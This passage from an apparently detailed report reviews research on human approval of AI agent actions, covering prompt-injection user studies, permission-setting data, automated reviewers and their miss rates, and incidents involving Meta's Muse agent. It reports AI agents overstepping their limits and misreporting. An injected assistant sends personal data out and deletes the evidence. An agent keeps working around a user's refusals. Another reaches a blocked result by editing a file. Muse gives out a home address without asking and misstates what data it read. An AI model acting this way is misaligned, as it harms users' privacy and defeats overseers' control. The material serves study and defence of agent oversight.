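In *Are You Sure?*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) hid both the purpose of the study and the cause of the agent's behaviour. They hired 303 people through a crowdsourcing platform to use an assistant for ordinary tasks such as choosing a job candidate, planning a trip or answering email. Each person did three of nine scenarios, and all nine contained an attack. Some attacks were in a document or web page, others in the assistant's stored knowledge or a tool's description. The assistant ran on GPT-4o, and the attacks succeeded 98.9% of the time in trial runs, so nearly everyone worked with a compromised assistant.

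Participants could talk to the assistant and decide what to do with its output, but the paper describes no dialog in which they could allow or deny a tool call. The study therefore measured how often people noticed that something was wrong, not how often they refused a tool call.

The researchers asked participants whether they had noticed anything unusual or questionable in the assistant's output. Those who answered "yes" or "unsure" counted as having perceived the attack, and those who also correctly described how it worked counted as having identified it. In the group that saw only a general disclaimer at the start, 8.6% perceived an attack and 2.7% identified it, so about seven in ten of those who perceived an attack did not correctly describe it. Vague suspicion might be enough to make someone press "deny", but it would not help them work out afterwards which data had leaked.

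Li and colleagues describe the 8.6% as a share of participants, but it is probably a share of tasks. The average across all groups was 14.1%, which would be about 43 of the 303 participants, but another table in the paper lists 85 people who perceived an attack. Both figures can be right if the percentage is a share of tasks, since each person did three. The study also had no scenario without an attack, so some of the people who answered "unsure" might have said the same about an assistant that was working properly.

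The email scenario comes closest to data exfiltration. Participants had to review and answer messages, one of which came from the attacker. That message led the assistant to collect personal details from other emails and send them to the attacker. The assistant then deleted the attacker's message and its own reply. Of the participants who had seen only the disclaimer, 9.3% noticed anything odd.

A confirmation prompt could have helped in this case, because it would have shown the recipient and the personal details before the reply went out. Participants could check only after the assistant had removed the evidence. A prompt would have made no difference in some of the other scenarios. For example, when hidden text in a CV led the assistant to rank a job candidate too highly, the assistant sent nothing, and the harm came from the participant following its advice.

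### Warnings that interrupt and warnings that reassure

The same study compared three warnings, and each participant saw only one kind. The first was a disclaimer shown once, at the start, and only 24% of the people who got it noticed it. The second was a small icon with a warning beside every answer. The third was an alert that interrupted the participant when the assistant produced suspicious output and stayed until they acknowledged it. Among participants, 8.6% perceived an attack with the disclaimer, 20.0% with the icon and 25.0% with the alert. Correct identification seems to have risen from 2.7% with the disclaimer to 17.2% with the alert, although the paper labels these two figures inconsistently.

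The alert helped much more in some tasks than in others.

| Task | Perceived an attack, disclaimer | Perceived an attack, interrupting alert |
|---|---|---|
| Writing cover letters | 6.3% | 40% |
| Searching the web | 9.8% | 50% |
| Planning a trip | 7.9% | 15% |
| Answering email | 9.3% | 15% |

Li and colleagues attribute the difference to the effort of checking. An odd spelling in a letter is easy to spot once an alert has made someone look, while checking an inbox or a fare comparison takes longer. In the email task, the assistant had also deleted its reply, which left less to find. An alert that says only that something may be wrong leaves all the investigation to the user.

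These percentages are based on few people. The paper gives the sizes of the three groups as 101, 103 and 99 in one place and as 183, 60 and 60 in its results. If the second set is right, about 20 people saw the alert in the email task, and 15% would be three of them. It is plausible that an interruption works better than a notice at the start, and this is consistent with research on browser warnings, but the study can't show whether the alert worked better than the constant reminder.

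Among participants who missed the attack, those who had seen the reminder or the alert often reported trusting AI systems more afterwards, and some said the warnings made them feel safer. Confirmation prompts may have the same effect. Someone who has answered many harmless prompts may come to believe that the client would point out anything dangerous, which it usually can't do.

Expertise did not appear to help participants notice attacks. Those with advanced IT or coding experience perceived attacks less often than the others under all three warnings, for example 6.8% against 9.6% with the disclaimer, but the gaps are small and the paper reports no significance test for them. Participants who were confident they could spot problems in an AI system's output did no better than those who were not. When asked which protections they wanted, 51.8% chose confirmation of sensitive actions such as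 sending email, and 61.1% chose warnings about risky output as it appears.

### Watching an agent on manipulative pages

A user who watches an agent work can see the page it is acting on, which an ordinary confirmation prompt does not show. Tang, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested how much this helps in *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents*. They built 16 websites, each containing one dark pattern, a design that pushes visitors towards a choice they would not otherwise make. Each of 22 people did eight tasks alone and oversaw an agent on the other eight by watching recordings of Operator, an OpenAI product that controls a web browser. Letting the recording play on counted as approval, and participants could skip the task if they disagreed with the agent's actions.

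In ten of the 16 tasks, participants avoided the manipulation more often when overseeing the agent. They avoided it equally often in four and less often in two. The paper's text reports an improvement in 14 tasks, which does not match its table. Several tasks put personal data at risk.

| Manipulation | Avoided when working alone | Avoided when overseeing the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Settings already switched on | 33.3% | 80.0% |
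| Confusingly worded consent question | 45.5% | 81.8% |
| Forced communication or disclosure | 25.0% | 50.0% |
| Registration made to look compulsory | 40.0% | 25.0% |

Each percentage comes from roughly ten people. Some of the improvement is also due to the agent. Tang and colleagues chose Operator because it had done best in an earlier test without human participants, in which it stopped to ask the user on all four of these pages.

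Participants often protected themselves without recognising the trick by stopping the task as soon as the agent did something unexpected, such as not scrolling through the terms and conditions. This habit is useful, but every website in the study was manipulative, so the results don't show how many honest tasks it would have interrupted.

Participants were less aware of the page when overseeing the agent. They reported noticing no manipulation in 66% of cases, compared with 59% when working alone. Several looked only at the product the agent had picked. One said, "The AI agent clicked one for me; I did not even see other ones." Thirteen of the 22 had to guess why the agent had made a choice, and eight said they missed actions because they were switching between its written plan and the live page. But participants almost always examined an action when the agent asked them to confirm it, for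 example before placing an order. They saw few such requests in an hour, so these were probably close to the best conditions for a confirmation prompt.

A larger study, *Comparing Human Oversight Strategies for Computer-Use Agents* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), compared four ways of supervising an agent, with 48 participants on live websites. The strategy affected how many problematic actions people encountered more reliably than it affected whether they corrected one they could see. With plan-based strategies, the agent took fewer problematic actions, but people were not correspondingly better at stepping in when one occurred. Participants' accounts in interviews suggested that intervention depended partly on whether a risky moment looked as if it needed a decision; covert actions usually don't look that way.

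### Clearer records and false confidence

If the prompt can't show enough, a client could give the user a readable record of the agent's work. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) tested two such records with 12 employees of a large technology firm. Participants judged whether an agent's finished answers to research questions were correct, and half were wrong. One display listed the agent's steps and screenshots. The other added a checklist of what a correct answer required, the assumptions the agent had made, and links from each item to the evidence.

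Participants who correctly found an error took an average of 230 seconds with the checklist and 271 seconds with the plain record. Overall accuracy was 77.1% with the checklist and 72.9% without it, a difference the researchers do not consider meaningful. According to counts reconstructed from the published averages, participants caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers with each display. The whole difference came from two correct answers that they wrongly rejected when they had only the plain record.

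Participants who missed an error rated their confidence at 4.82 out of 7 with the checklist, compared with 3.64 with the plain record. With 11 misses in each condition, the estimated difference is rough, and its interval starts at about zero. The direction of the difference is worrying for confirmation prompts, because a user who is confident in a wrong judgement has no reason to look again.

The source of the checklist probably matters. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues prepared it by hand but followed the agent's own account, so a requirement got a green tick even if the agent wrongly reported having met it. In the invoice study, by contrast, the facts on the screen came from a recorder that doesn't use the agent's reports about itself. An attacker who controls the agent's output could fill the first kind of checklist with ticks. The attacker could also falsify the agent's explanation of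 why it needs an action in any confirmation prompt that includes one.

In an earlier round of the same research, participants who accepted a wrong answer often said they did so because the agent's steps had looked reasonable. Participants caught 39% of errors with a flowchart of the steps and 65% with a list of requirements and assumptions, though the two displays came with different questions and the list took longer to review. The steps in a leak caused by an injected instruction can also look reasonable, since an assistant reads files and attaches them to emails in legitimate tasks too.

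Programmers show a similar pattern when they check code. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people did programming tasks with a coding agent that sometimes introduced defects. Participants readily identified faulty code when it visibly failed a check, but when the defect passed the checks, they often missed it and remained highly confident. Some ran generic checks that could not have exposed the fault, and others saw evidence of it and misread it. The study did not examine approvals or involve an attacker, but it is relevant because a successful data leak also produces no error message.

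### The price of more information

In the four-interface study, showing the exact arguments cut unsafe approvals by 11.7 points and added about seven seconds to each decision. Showing the restriction and the log together cut them by another 10.8 points and added 15 seconds. Because both appeared at once, the study can't separate their effects. The restriction is often a single sentence, so if it produced most of the benefit, a client could get that benefit with very little extra reading time by repeating the user's own words above the buttons. That would be easy to test, and worth testing before anyone builds a longer log.

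At the study's median times, a user would need about 11 minutes to answer 40 prompts with the conventional interface, 22 with the facts arranged around the consequence, and 26 with the log. Volunteers also rated both of the fuller interfaces as much more demanding than the conventional one. They denied 14% of legitimate requests with the arranged version and 8% with the conventional prompt, so in a session of 40 harmless prompts a user would block about six instead of three. Few people would accept that for every call. A client could show the fuller display only for actions that send data out, so users would see it rarely enough to read it.

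Even with the arranged version, volunteers approved 29 of 120 unsafe requests. At that rate, at least one of three independent attempts would succeed about 56% of the time, compared with about 91% for the conventional prompt. Users who rarely see a violation will probably do worse, but none of these studies measured how much worse.

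## Logs, interviews and incident reports from everyday use

In everyday use, people approve nearly all the confirmation prompts they see. Anthropic reported in March 2026 that Claude Code users accepted 93% of them, and in August it gave the figure as 97%. Users reject a much larger share, 39%, of the plans that the agent proposes for a piece of work.

### What an approval rate leaves out

An approval rate combines harmful and harmless requests. Suppose 10,000 prompts include ten that would leak data, and users deny 300. The approval rate is 97% whether those denials stop all ten leaks, along with 290 harmless actions, or stop none of the leaks. On its own, that rate would prove that users approved harmful actions only if more than 3% of the requests were harmful, which is unlikely in ordinary coding.

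To make the rate informative, Anthropic would have to publish how many of the requests were harmful and how many of the harmful ones users denied. That would require someone to grade a random sample of requests afterwards with the whole session in view. The reasons for denials matter too, because a developer may refuse a command only to run the tests first, which isn't a sign of vigilance. Response times would help show whether users read the prompts or answered by reflex.

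Anthropic takes the high rate as a sign that many users click through without reviewing. The experiment with 1,053 testers is much stronger evidence of this than the rate, because the experimenters knew which request was harmful.

Between March and August, the share of prompts that users denied fell from 7% to 3%. Changes in settings should have raised it, since standing permissions remove the easiest approvals from the count and people who approve everything are likely to turn the prompts off. Perhaps newer models propose fewer objectionable actions, or users have grown tired of reading the prompts. Anthropic did not publish how it calculated either figure, so a change in counting could also explain the drop.

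The 39% rejection rate for plans does show that Claude Code users still say no. But a plan is prose about the user's own goal, it comes before the work starts, and rejecting it usually means only a short wait for a better one. Someone who rejects a plan because it restructures the wrong module has not detected a danger. The gap between 39% and 3% probably comes partly from how often there is something to object to, and only partly from how closely people look.

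### Settings that remove the prompt

In June 2026, 25% of interactive Claude Code sessions started in the mode that skips nearly all prompts. By then, 62% of users had used that mode or clicked "don't ask again" for a shell command at least once. If leaks were spread evenly across sessions, prompts could have stopped at most about 75% of them, even if users never made a mistake. The actual limit was lower, because permissions like "don't ask again" also remove prompts from the remaining sessions.

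Almost half of active users of the command-line version (49.5%) had written a rule that lets some shell commands run without asking. Anthropic reports that 5% allow any shell command and another 43% allow every command that starts a general-purpose program such as Python, which is nearly as permissive. It doesn't make clear whether these are shares of all users or only of those with a rule. If they are shares of all users, close to half of users have given the agent almost unrestricted use of the shell. If they are shares of those with a rule, about a quarter have. The share of users with such rules was growing by roughly five percentage points every five weeks.

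OpenAI has seen the same habit among its own staff. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, write that a "sizable minority" of internal Codex users allow all commands that begin with "python". One settings file pre-approved a command that starts Codex with its checks switched off. These people work at a company that builds agents, so they probably don't do this out of ignorance of what an agent can do. Trębacz and colleagues blame the prompts, which interrupt people for mundane network calls and simple scripts until they look for ways to avoid the prompts.

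Experienced users also tend to give agents more freedom. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) covers users who signed up after September 2025. Those with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, compared with more than 40% for those who had reached 750 sessions. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in around 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each action to watching the agent and stepping in. Some of the difference may arise because people who disliked or distrusted the tool stopped using it before their 750th session.

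Watching a coding agent and interrupting it is a reasonable way to supervise it when it starts to rewrite the wrong file. This works badly for data leaks, because an email or web request takes only a moment and the data is gone before the user can stop it. The most common reason people interrupted was to supply missing technical context or a correction (32%), followed by the agent being slow or doing too much (17%).

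In the same study, Anthropic had a model judge almost a million tool calls that outside developers' software made through its API, and only 0.8% appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. A client that asked for confirmation only on those would prompt about eight times per 1,000 calls, rarely enough for people to read each prompt. It would still miss leaks through web addresses. The model judged each call without seeing the rest of the session, and Anthropic could not tell whether some of the actions were simulations.

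### Harm in flagged sessions

Anthropic has published one comparison that comes close to measuring outcomes in real work. In May and June 2026, it examined Claude Code sessions that its safety pipeline had flagged for review, all from accounts that had agreed to the use of their data. A model graded each session on two scales from 0 to 10. The first rated the severity of harm, with 0 for overwriting a scratch file, 7 for deleting rows from a production database and 10 for leaking a company's entire source code. The second rated how explicitly the user had asked for the action, so that Anthropic could exclude harm the user had requested.

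Among the flagged sessions, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained an action of severity 7 or above that the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those with automated review. The share was higher with manual approval at every severity level Anthropic tested.

Both percentages are shares of flagged sessions, so they depend on what the pipeline flags. Suppose people run 10,000 sessions in each mode, and ten in each end in serious harm. If the pipeline flags 160 manual sessions and 420 automatically reviewed ones, including all the harmful ones, the shares would be 6.3% and 2.4%, even though the modes are equally safe. Automatically reviewed sessions might attract more flags because they can run longer and contain more actions that trigger a flag. The bias could also go the other way, since a longer session gives the agent more chances to do harm. Anthropic did not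 publish how many sessions it flagged in each mode, or how many it left unflagged.

Users had also chosen their mode, because automated review was still optional. Developers who adopted it early may have had different projects and habits from those who kept the prompts, and better backups. Restricting the sample to accounts that share their data probably also excludes companies with the most confidential code.

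The comparison also can't show that people approved the harmful actions, because standing permissions may have let some of them through without a prompt. In auto mode, Claude Code sets aside the broadest of these permissions and sends the commands to the reviewer, so some of the gap may exist because auto mode checks more commands. The severity scale also mixes deletions with leaks, and Anthropic did not report leaks separately. Still, the result points in the same direction as the tester study and has the advantage of coming from people's own projects. It is modest evidence that manual approval, as people had set it up by mid-2026, let more serious harm through than auto mode did.

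### What practitioners look at and what they refuse

Logs record what people clicked but not what they looked at before clicking. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Larissa Salerno and colleagues interviewed 18 software practitioners between June and August 2026, then surveyed 115 others to see whether the same patterns held. Eight of the 115 had never noticed an agent asking for permission, and the other 107 answered the questions about permissions.

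Many users look at only part of a request. Of those surveyed, 31.8% said they check the file it names, and 25.2% concentrate on the command or the title. A user with either habit would notice an agent opening a password file, but not that a file named report.csv contains supplier invoices.

Respondents were most comfortable granting read-only access. When asked what makes them more likely to agree, 98.1% chose it and 81.3% chose access with clear limits. This makes sense when the concern is damage to code, because reading changes nothing. But data exfiltration starts with reading, and a project folder may hold access keys that the user has forgotten about.

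They also described firm limits. Some 61.7% would never let an agent have sensitive data, 58.9% would never give it email or other personal information, and 56.1% would never grant it administrator rights. The limit on email would rule out an assistant that sends email for them. These answers seem inconsistent with Anthropic's settings data, in which 62% of users had used the mode without prompts or clicked "don't ask again". An agent running without prompts can usually read whatever its user can read, including the data that many people say they would always withhold. The two groups are different, so the figures can't show how many individuals contradict themselves, but people can easily have a rule about secrets and never connect it to a setting they chose to save clicks.

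The survey answers about attention also seem inconsistent. Although 70.1% said they pay close attention to permissions, fewer than half said they read the requests carefully, and 33.6% said they had become less careful over time. Salerno and colleagues think the last figure is probably too low because it is self-reported. One interviewee explained that clicking every ten seconds defeated the point of working faster. Another said that with three hours to deliver something, they would read nothing and test the result afterwards.

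Checking afterwards is a common substitute for approving actions in advance. Among respondents, 52.3% inspect the result once the agent has finished, and 40.2% let it run with little monitoring. Both approaches work tolerably for code, because a developer can restore an earlier version, but neither helps once a message has been sent. The respondents were volunteers, many recruited through the researchers' contacts and online communities, so they may have stronger views about permissions than most people who use these tools.

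### Sharing data when the request sounds reasonable

Most people who use a personal assistant will face requests to share data rather than to run shell commands. In *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) asked 205 people in the United States to train an imaginary future assistant, and kept the answers of 203. (This is a different team from the Wu and colleagues who surveyed developers about approval.) In each of 20 scenarios, participants decided whether the assistant could share particular data with a tool, and could answer yes or no, permanently or just once. In five scenarios, the request included data that the task did not need. All 20 carried a warning that the request might include unneeded data.

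Before giving permission, participants had also picked out the data they thought a task required. They shared unneeded data about 78% of the time when they believed it was necessary, and still shared it about 38% of the time when they had correctly judged it unnecessary. Only 3.0% of participants never shared any unneeded data.

Participants' decisions depended heavily on what the data was called. They withheld their US social security number in 46.3% of cases where the task required it, but shared the name of their online workspace in 88.9% of cases where the task did not require it. They gave permanent permission for 55.6% of entertainment data but 22.2% of financial data. People therefore seem to answer more carefully when a prompt names an obvious secret than when it names less obviously sensitive data. An attacker who can steer the agent will choose the label, and can also supply the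 kind of plausible need that led participants to share.

The study only loosely reflects everyday use. No real data was transferred, and the researchers decided which data each task needed. The opening questions about privacy and the constant warning probably made participants more guarded than usual.

### When people want to be asked

Fewer prompts at better moments might keep people's attention. Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025) tested this in *When Should Users Check?* with 48 people who supervised simulated agents that shopped online, edited images and played a cooking game. In one condition, participants checked the agent's work only at the end. In the other, the agent also paused at points that a mathematical model had chosen.

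The model computes the schedule of checks with the shortest expected time, based on the seconds a user spends on each check, the time needed to find a mistake and redo everything after it, and the agent's chance of getting each step right. In the shopping task, each of the eight steps had an 87.5% chance of being correct, so the chance of a run with no mistakes was 0.875⁸, or about 34%. At that rate, a few early checks save more time than they take.

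Tasks took 229 seconds on average with the intermediate checks and 265 without them, a saving of 13.5%. Almost all of the saving came from runs with an early mistake, which took about 29% less time. When the mistake came late, the extra checks took slightly more time than they saved. Of the 48 participants, 39 preferred the intermediate checks, and 77% disagreed that the checks disrupted their work. Each check was also 38% quicker than a check at the end, because people had only the latest steps to consider.

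People seem willing to accept well-placed questions. They had good reason to in this study, where six of each participant's seven runs contained an error. But the pauses came after the work that users were checking. The model is based on the assumption that the agent can redo a faulty step, and redoing a step does not undo a leak. If an agent sends the payroll file at step four, a pause after step six only lets the user find out sooner. Zhou and colleagues counted time as the only loss, and they suggest that later versions add mandatory checks before high-stakes actions, however reliable the agent appears to be.

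### Private data that got out

In late September 2026, Matt Robb, a Toronto content creator who reviews consumer technology, let Meta's new agent, Muse, handle his listings on Facebook Marketplace. Within a day, Muse accepted an offer for a computer keyboard and gave the buyer Robb's home address. When the buyer arrived at night, Robb's account automatically replied "Yep, I'm here!", but Robb was out and knew nothing about the sale. The Associated Press reported the incident in *He let Meta's AI agent sell a keyboard* (Los Angeles Times, 2026).

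Muse answered the buyer's question by giving out the address without prompting Robb first. Robb learned that it could do this because he had granted "always allow" permissions when he first connected Muse to his Marketplace profile, which held his pickup address. He had assumed that the agent would still check with him before accepting an offer or giving out the address. There was no attacker, and sellers normally give buyers the address once they agree on a sale. The disclosure was harmful because Robb had not agreed to one. He would almost certainly have recognised the problem in a prompt that showed the address and the buyer, since he knew he wasn't home.

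Afterwards, according to TechRadar's *‘You gotta never do that again’*, Robb told Muse not to agree to a pickup without checking with him. Such an instruction works only if the model follows it, whereas a permission setting makes the client ask for approval. Muse had already failed to keep to a limit Robb set for another item, when it suggested that he would take $100 less than his minimum, an error Meta acknowledged. He later disconnected the agent from most of his apps.

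A second case from the same month remains in dispute. Jason Aten, a columnist for Inc., was discussing the new iPhone with a podcast co-host in Apple's Messages app when Muse suggested the topic to him as an article. *Meta's Muse AI agent accused of accessing sensitive user data*, in Tom's Hardware, reports that Muse told him it had seen only notifications on his Mac. Aten then found that it was copying the Mac's message database and had reached row 187,462. He says he never gave it the system permission this requires. Meta says the feature is opt-in and that users have to switch on both that permission and a connector for Messages. Either no prompt covered the copying, as Aten's account implies, or he approved it at some point without realising what it allowed, as Meta's implies. On both accounts, the co-host was not asked for consent, although Muse also had the co-host's messages.

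Other reports leave out what the user saw. TechCentral's *Meta’s new AI agent can spend your money on your behalf* (2026) carried an agency report on 9 September of complaints by Meta employees, made before the launch, that Muse worked around its safeguards and exposed users' photos, but it does not mention whether a prompt appeared. Anthropic likewise does not say whether anyone approved the upload of the engineer's access token.

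| Case | Did a prompt appear before the data moved? | What the user did |
|---|---|---|
| Muse gives a buyer Robb's address, September 2026 | No, he had chosen "always allow" | Found out afterwards, then disconnected most apps |
| Muse reads Aten's messages, September 2026 | None, by his account; Meta says access is opt-in | Traced the copying himself |
| Muse exposes users' photos before launch, reported September 2026 | Not reported | Not reported; employees complained |
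| Anthropic's agent uploads an access token, logged by March 2026 | Not reported | Not reported |
| Anthropic's agent tries to publish an internal report, reported August 2026 | No, the automated reviewer blocked the attempt | Decided what the agent should do next |

Nobody in these cases stopped a leak by denying a request. That is weaker evidence against prompts than it seems, because a leak that somebody stops doesn't make the news. A user who denies a request to send an odd email may never learn what the email was for. Failures come to light more easily, especially when they happen to technology writers.

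Anthropic collected 52 real overreaching actions to test its automated reviewer. Employees had denied some of these actions, and others were discovered afterwards. So people at Anthropic sometimes refuse a dangerous action when asked, but Anthropic did not publish how many of the 52 were denied, or whether any of the denied actions would have sent data out.

A denial may also block less than the user thinks. One practitioner interviewed by Salerno and colleagues was debugging with Codex in a mode that should have asked for permission, and refused several requests. The requests eventually stopped, but the agent kept working, and the interviewee believed it had found a way around the refusals. Salerno and colleagues note that an agent may legitimately look for another route after a denial, but that this user could not tell whether the new route respected the earlier limit. They want clients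 to let people distinguish between refusing one action and ruling out a whole approach. Someone who refuses to let an agent email a file to a stranger usually means that the file should not leave at all, but the client records only the refusal of that one email.

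## Tests of automated review and technical limits beside human approval

In Anthropic's tests, the automated reviewer in Claude Code let through 5.7% of simulated leaks and wrongly blocked 0.4% of ordinary tool calls. Researchers in Hong Kong and Zurich tested it on deliberately ambiguous requests, and 81% of the unsafe actions went ahead. The results don't necessarily conflict, because the two tests posed different problems.

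### How the reviewer decides

Anthropic described the design in March 2026. When a tool returns a result, a detector scans it for text that looks like an attempt to hijack the agent. If it finds any, it adds a warning before the agent reads the result. When the agent later proposes a call, the reviewer reads the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the tool results.

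The reviewer doesn't see the agent's explanations or the tool results, so a misled agent can't persuade it and planted text doesn't reach it. Suppose a user asks the agent to email a summary to Anna, but text planted in her contact record tells the agent to copy every message to another address. The reviewer sees the request and a call with two recipients, and nothing the user typed accounts for the second one. If the planted text had instead replaced Anna's address with a similar one, the reviewer would have little evidence of the change, because it never saw the real address. Anthropic accepts this limitation in return for resistance to injection.

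Anthropic also varied what the reviewer could read. The reviewer did worse on real cases of overreach when it also read the agent's text and the tool results. When it read only the tool calls, it missed the fewest dangerous actions but blocked actions that users had plainly asked for.

Many calls skip the reviewer, including read-only calls and edits to files inside the project folder, which a developer can inspect and undo through version control. Calls that match a narrow standing permission usually skip it too. Any other call gets a quick yes-or-no check, which Anthropic set to err towards blocking. If that check flags the call, the same model reconsiders it with step-by-step reasoning and can allow it.

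According to Anthropic's current documentation, the reviewer's built-in hard block covers data exfiltration, and no user request can lift it. Other risky actions get a softer block, which a listed exception or a direct request can lift. For example, "clean up the repo" doesn't authorise overwriting a branch's history, but "force-push this branch" does, because it names the action. The reviewer uses a list of trusted places to decide what counts as sending data out. By default, the list contains only the working folder and the online copies of the current project, so a company's own cloud storage counts as outside until somebody adds it.

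After a block, the agent looks for another way to proceed. The system asks the user to decide only after repeated blocks, except for the few actions that always prompt.

### Error rates in Anthropic's tests

Anthropic tested the reviewer on ordinary tool calls from its employees, on overreaching actions that agents had actually attempted, and on generated attempts to send data out, many of them disguised.

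| Test set | Error measured | Quick check alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 ordinary calls | Wrongly blocked | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| 52 real overreaching actions | Missed | 6.6% | 17% |
| 1,000 generated leaks | Missed | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The quick check alone would stop 85 of every 1,000 harmless calls, while the two stages together stop four. That reduction makes the reviewer usable, but the second stage also triples the share of leaks that get through.

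The 17% is the least certain of these figures. It corresponds to about nine misses, so the true rate could plausibly be between 9% and 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the reviewer had identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For example, one user asked the agent to "clean up" a proposed code change, and the reviewer treated this as permission to overwrite the change's history. Anthropic tried rewording the reviewer's instructions but found no fix whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

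Later in 2026, Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, spent two weeks inserting synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions. One of its three sets of attacks concerned data exfiltration. Apollo gave Anthropic some of the successful attacks, and Anthropic strengthened the reviewer, mainly by telling it more about its surroundings, such as whether a code repository is public. Apollo then retested it on attacks Anthropic had never seen. The reviewer caught about half of the attacks it had previously missed and missed about 2% of those it had previously caught.

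Across all the attacks, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. That total includes the attacks Anthropic had used to make the improvements, so the result on the unseen attacks is better evidence. If the reviewer had started at 12% on those too, it would have ended at just under 8%, which suggests that most of the improvement carried over to unseen attacks. Anthropic warns against reading 7% as the miss rate in everyday use, because Apollo designed the attacks to find failures. Anthropic did not publish a separate rate for the exfiltration set.

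At a 7% miss rate, an agent that made three independent attempts would get at least one through about 20% of the time. The real figure is probably lower, because a model that has blocked one version of a request is likely to block a similar one. Control returns automatically to the user after three blocks, which limits the damage but also means that a person has to judge a persistent attacker's next request.

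### The prompt-injection test

In July 2026, Trajectory Labs ran 72 prompt-injection scenarios ten times each against Claude Code and Codex, in a test that Anthropic commissioned. A successful attack would have caused the user irreversible harm, such as a leak of sensitive data or a fraudulent payment. Anthropic did not see the scenarios beforehand.

| Product and models | Attacks that succeeded without review | With automated review |
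|---|---|---|
| Claude Code with Fable 5, Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 | 0.09% on average | 0 of 720 for each model |
| Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol | 19.03% (137 of 720) | 5.83% (42 of 720) |

Anthropic published the Codex results as percentages, and the counts in the table are calculated from them. The Claude models resisted nearly every attack without any reviewer. An average attack success rate of 0.09% would be two successes in 2,160 attempts, so the reviewer and the detector had almost nothing left to stop. The test is good evidence that those models resisted those attacks, but it hardly measures how well Anthropic's reviewer works.

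The Codex results are more informative about review, because many attacks succeeded without it. OpenAI's reviewer cut the number of successful attacks by about 70%, but 42 still succeeded. OpenAI has since updated the reviewer, so the 5.83% figure may be out of date.

Trajectory Labs also built its own connection to the web browser, which left out the safeguards in each company's browser extension. The attackers had tuned their attacks against an older Claude model, so the attacks were new to every model in the test. The attackers also did not adapt them to the defence they were facing, as a determined attacker would. Ten runs of one scenario are far from independent, so the zero is weak evidence about attacks unlike the 72 tested.

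### Ambiguous requests

In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) tested Claude Code's reviewer on tasks with no attacker. They built AmPermBench, a set of 128 requests a developer might make, such as cancelling old jobs on a shared computing cluster or deleting outdated files. The requests differed in how precisely they named the target, how many items they might affect and whether live systems were at risk. A fixed rule determined which items each request covered. An agent running Claude Sonnet 4.6 carried out the requests in auto mode, and the researchers classified the 253 changes it attempted.

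| Actions | Unsafe actions allowed | Safe actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| All 253 | 115 of 142 (81.0%) | 22 of 111 (19.8%) |
| The 160 that reached the reviewer | 64 of 91 (70.3%) | 22 of 69 (31.9%) |
| The 93 file edits that skipped it | 51 of 51 | 0 of 42 |

More than a third of the changes skipped the reviewer because they were edits to files in the project folder. In one example, the reviewer blocked a command to cancel somebody else's job, but the agent could get the same result by deleting the job's entry from a file, an edit that nothing checked. *Shall We Approve?* (2026), a comparison of approval systems that used version 2.1.288 of Claude Code, notes that edits allowed in the working folder still skip the reviewer.

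This gap matters less directly for data exfiltration, because editing a local file sends nothing. But an edit can put data into a file that a later call sends, as when the agent wrote raw invoice rows into report.csv. Ji and colleagues leave open whether automated review has similar gaps for leaks.

The 70.3% is harder to discount because it covers only actions that the reviewer checked. Ji and colleagues say it isn't comparable with Anthropic's 17%, because they deliberately placed permitted and forbidden targets side by side. But in March, Anthropic had given two cases very similar to theirs as examples of what the reviewer would block: deleting branches after a vague request, and cancelling a job that might belong to someone else. In AmPermBench, 17 of 22 unsafe branch deletions went through.

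The reviewer missed 94.4% of unsafe actions when the request named a single target and 77.6% when it covered a wide range. Ji and colleagues suspect that it reacts to how much an action affects and seldom checks whether the target is correct, though differences between the tasks explain part of the gap. If they are right, this is a serious weakness in a safeguard against leaks, because a typical leak is one ordinary file sent to the wrong recipient.

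Ji and colleagues tested one model on simulated systems in April 2026, before Anthropic announced its improvements. A language model classified the actions, and a person who checked 50 of them agreed on 44. The study had no human reviewers for comparison. A developer who knew which jobs were theirs might have done much better if they read the job numbers.

### Can one model check another?

Wang and colleagues object that using one language model to guard another is circular, since text that can mislead the agent may also mislead the judge. They cite evidence that models trained as judges become much less accurate on material unlike their training examples. Restricting what the judge reads, as Anthropic did, can reduce the risk. An attacker then has to get past the detector and steer the agent into a call that the judge, which has not read the hostile text, accepts as what the user wanted.

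The restriction doesn't keep out all outside text. *Ajar* (2026), a study of how much unneeded access agent defences leave open, put instructions to make particular calls in the user's own input, and auto mode allowed every call. Auto mode is designed to do this for most actions, because a direct request from the user lifts the softer blocks. But people also paste emails and documents into their messages, and the reviewer may then mistake a stranger's words for the user's. According to Anthropic, the reviewer also reads the project's instruction file, which often comes with somebody else's code. Auto mode ignores reviewer settings stored in a project's folder, because whoever wrote the project could otherwise use them to grant exceptions, but the instruction file arrives with the project in the same way.

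Wang and colleagues also object that some decisions depend on facts the user never typed. A better reviewing model can't supply those facts, even if nobody could mislead it. In the Muse case, only Matt Robb knew whether he wanted to sell his keyboard that evening.

Michael and Roesner found that commercial agents tend to offer either constant prompts or an automated reviewer with little transparency or control. Claude Code has since partly addressed this by letting users print the rules its reviewer applies and add their own. Users can also look up blocked actions, but these would not include a leak that the reviewer wrongly approved.

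Customizing the hard blocks can accidentally remove the rule against data exfiltration. A user's own list replaces the built-in blocks unless it includes a marker that stands for them.

### Sandboxes and lists of destinations

A sandbox limits what a command can do while it runs, so nobody has to judge beforehand whether the command is harmful. Claude Code can skip the permission prompt for a sandboxed command because the operating system confines it to certain folders and network addresses. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) reports that sandboxing cut permission prompts by 84% in the company's internal use.

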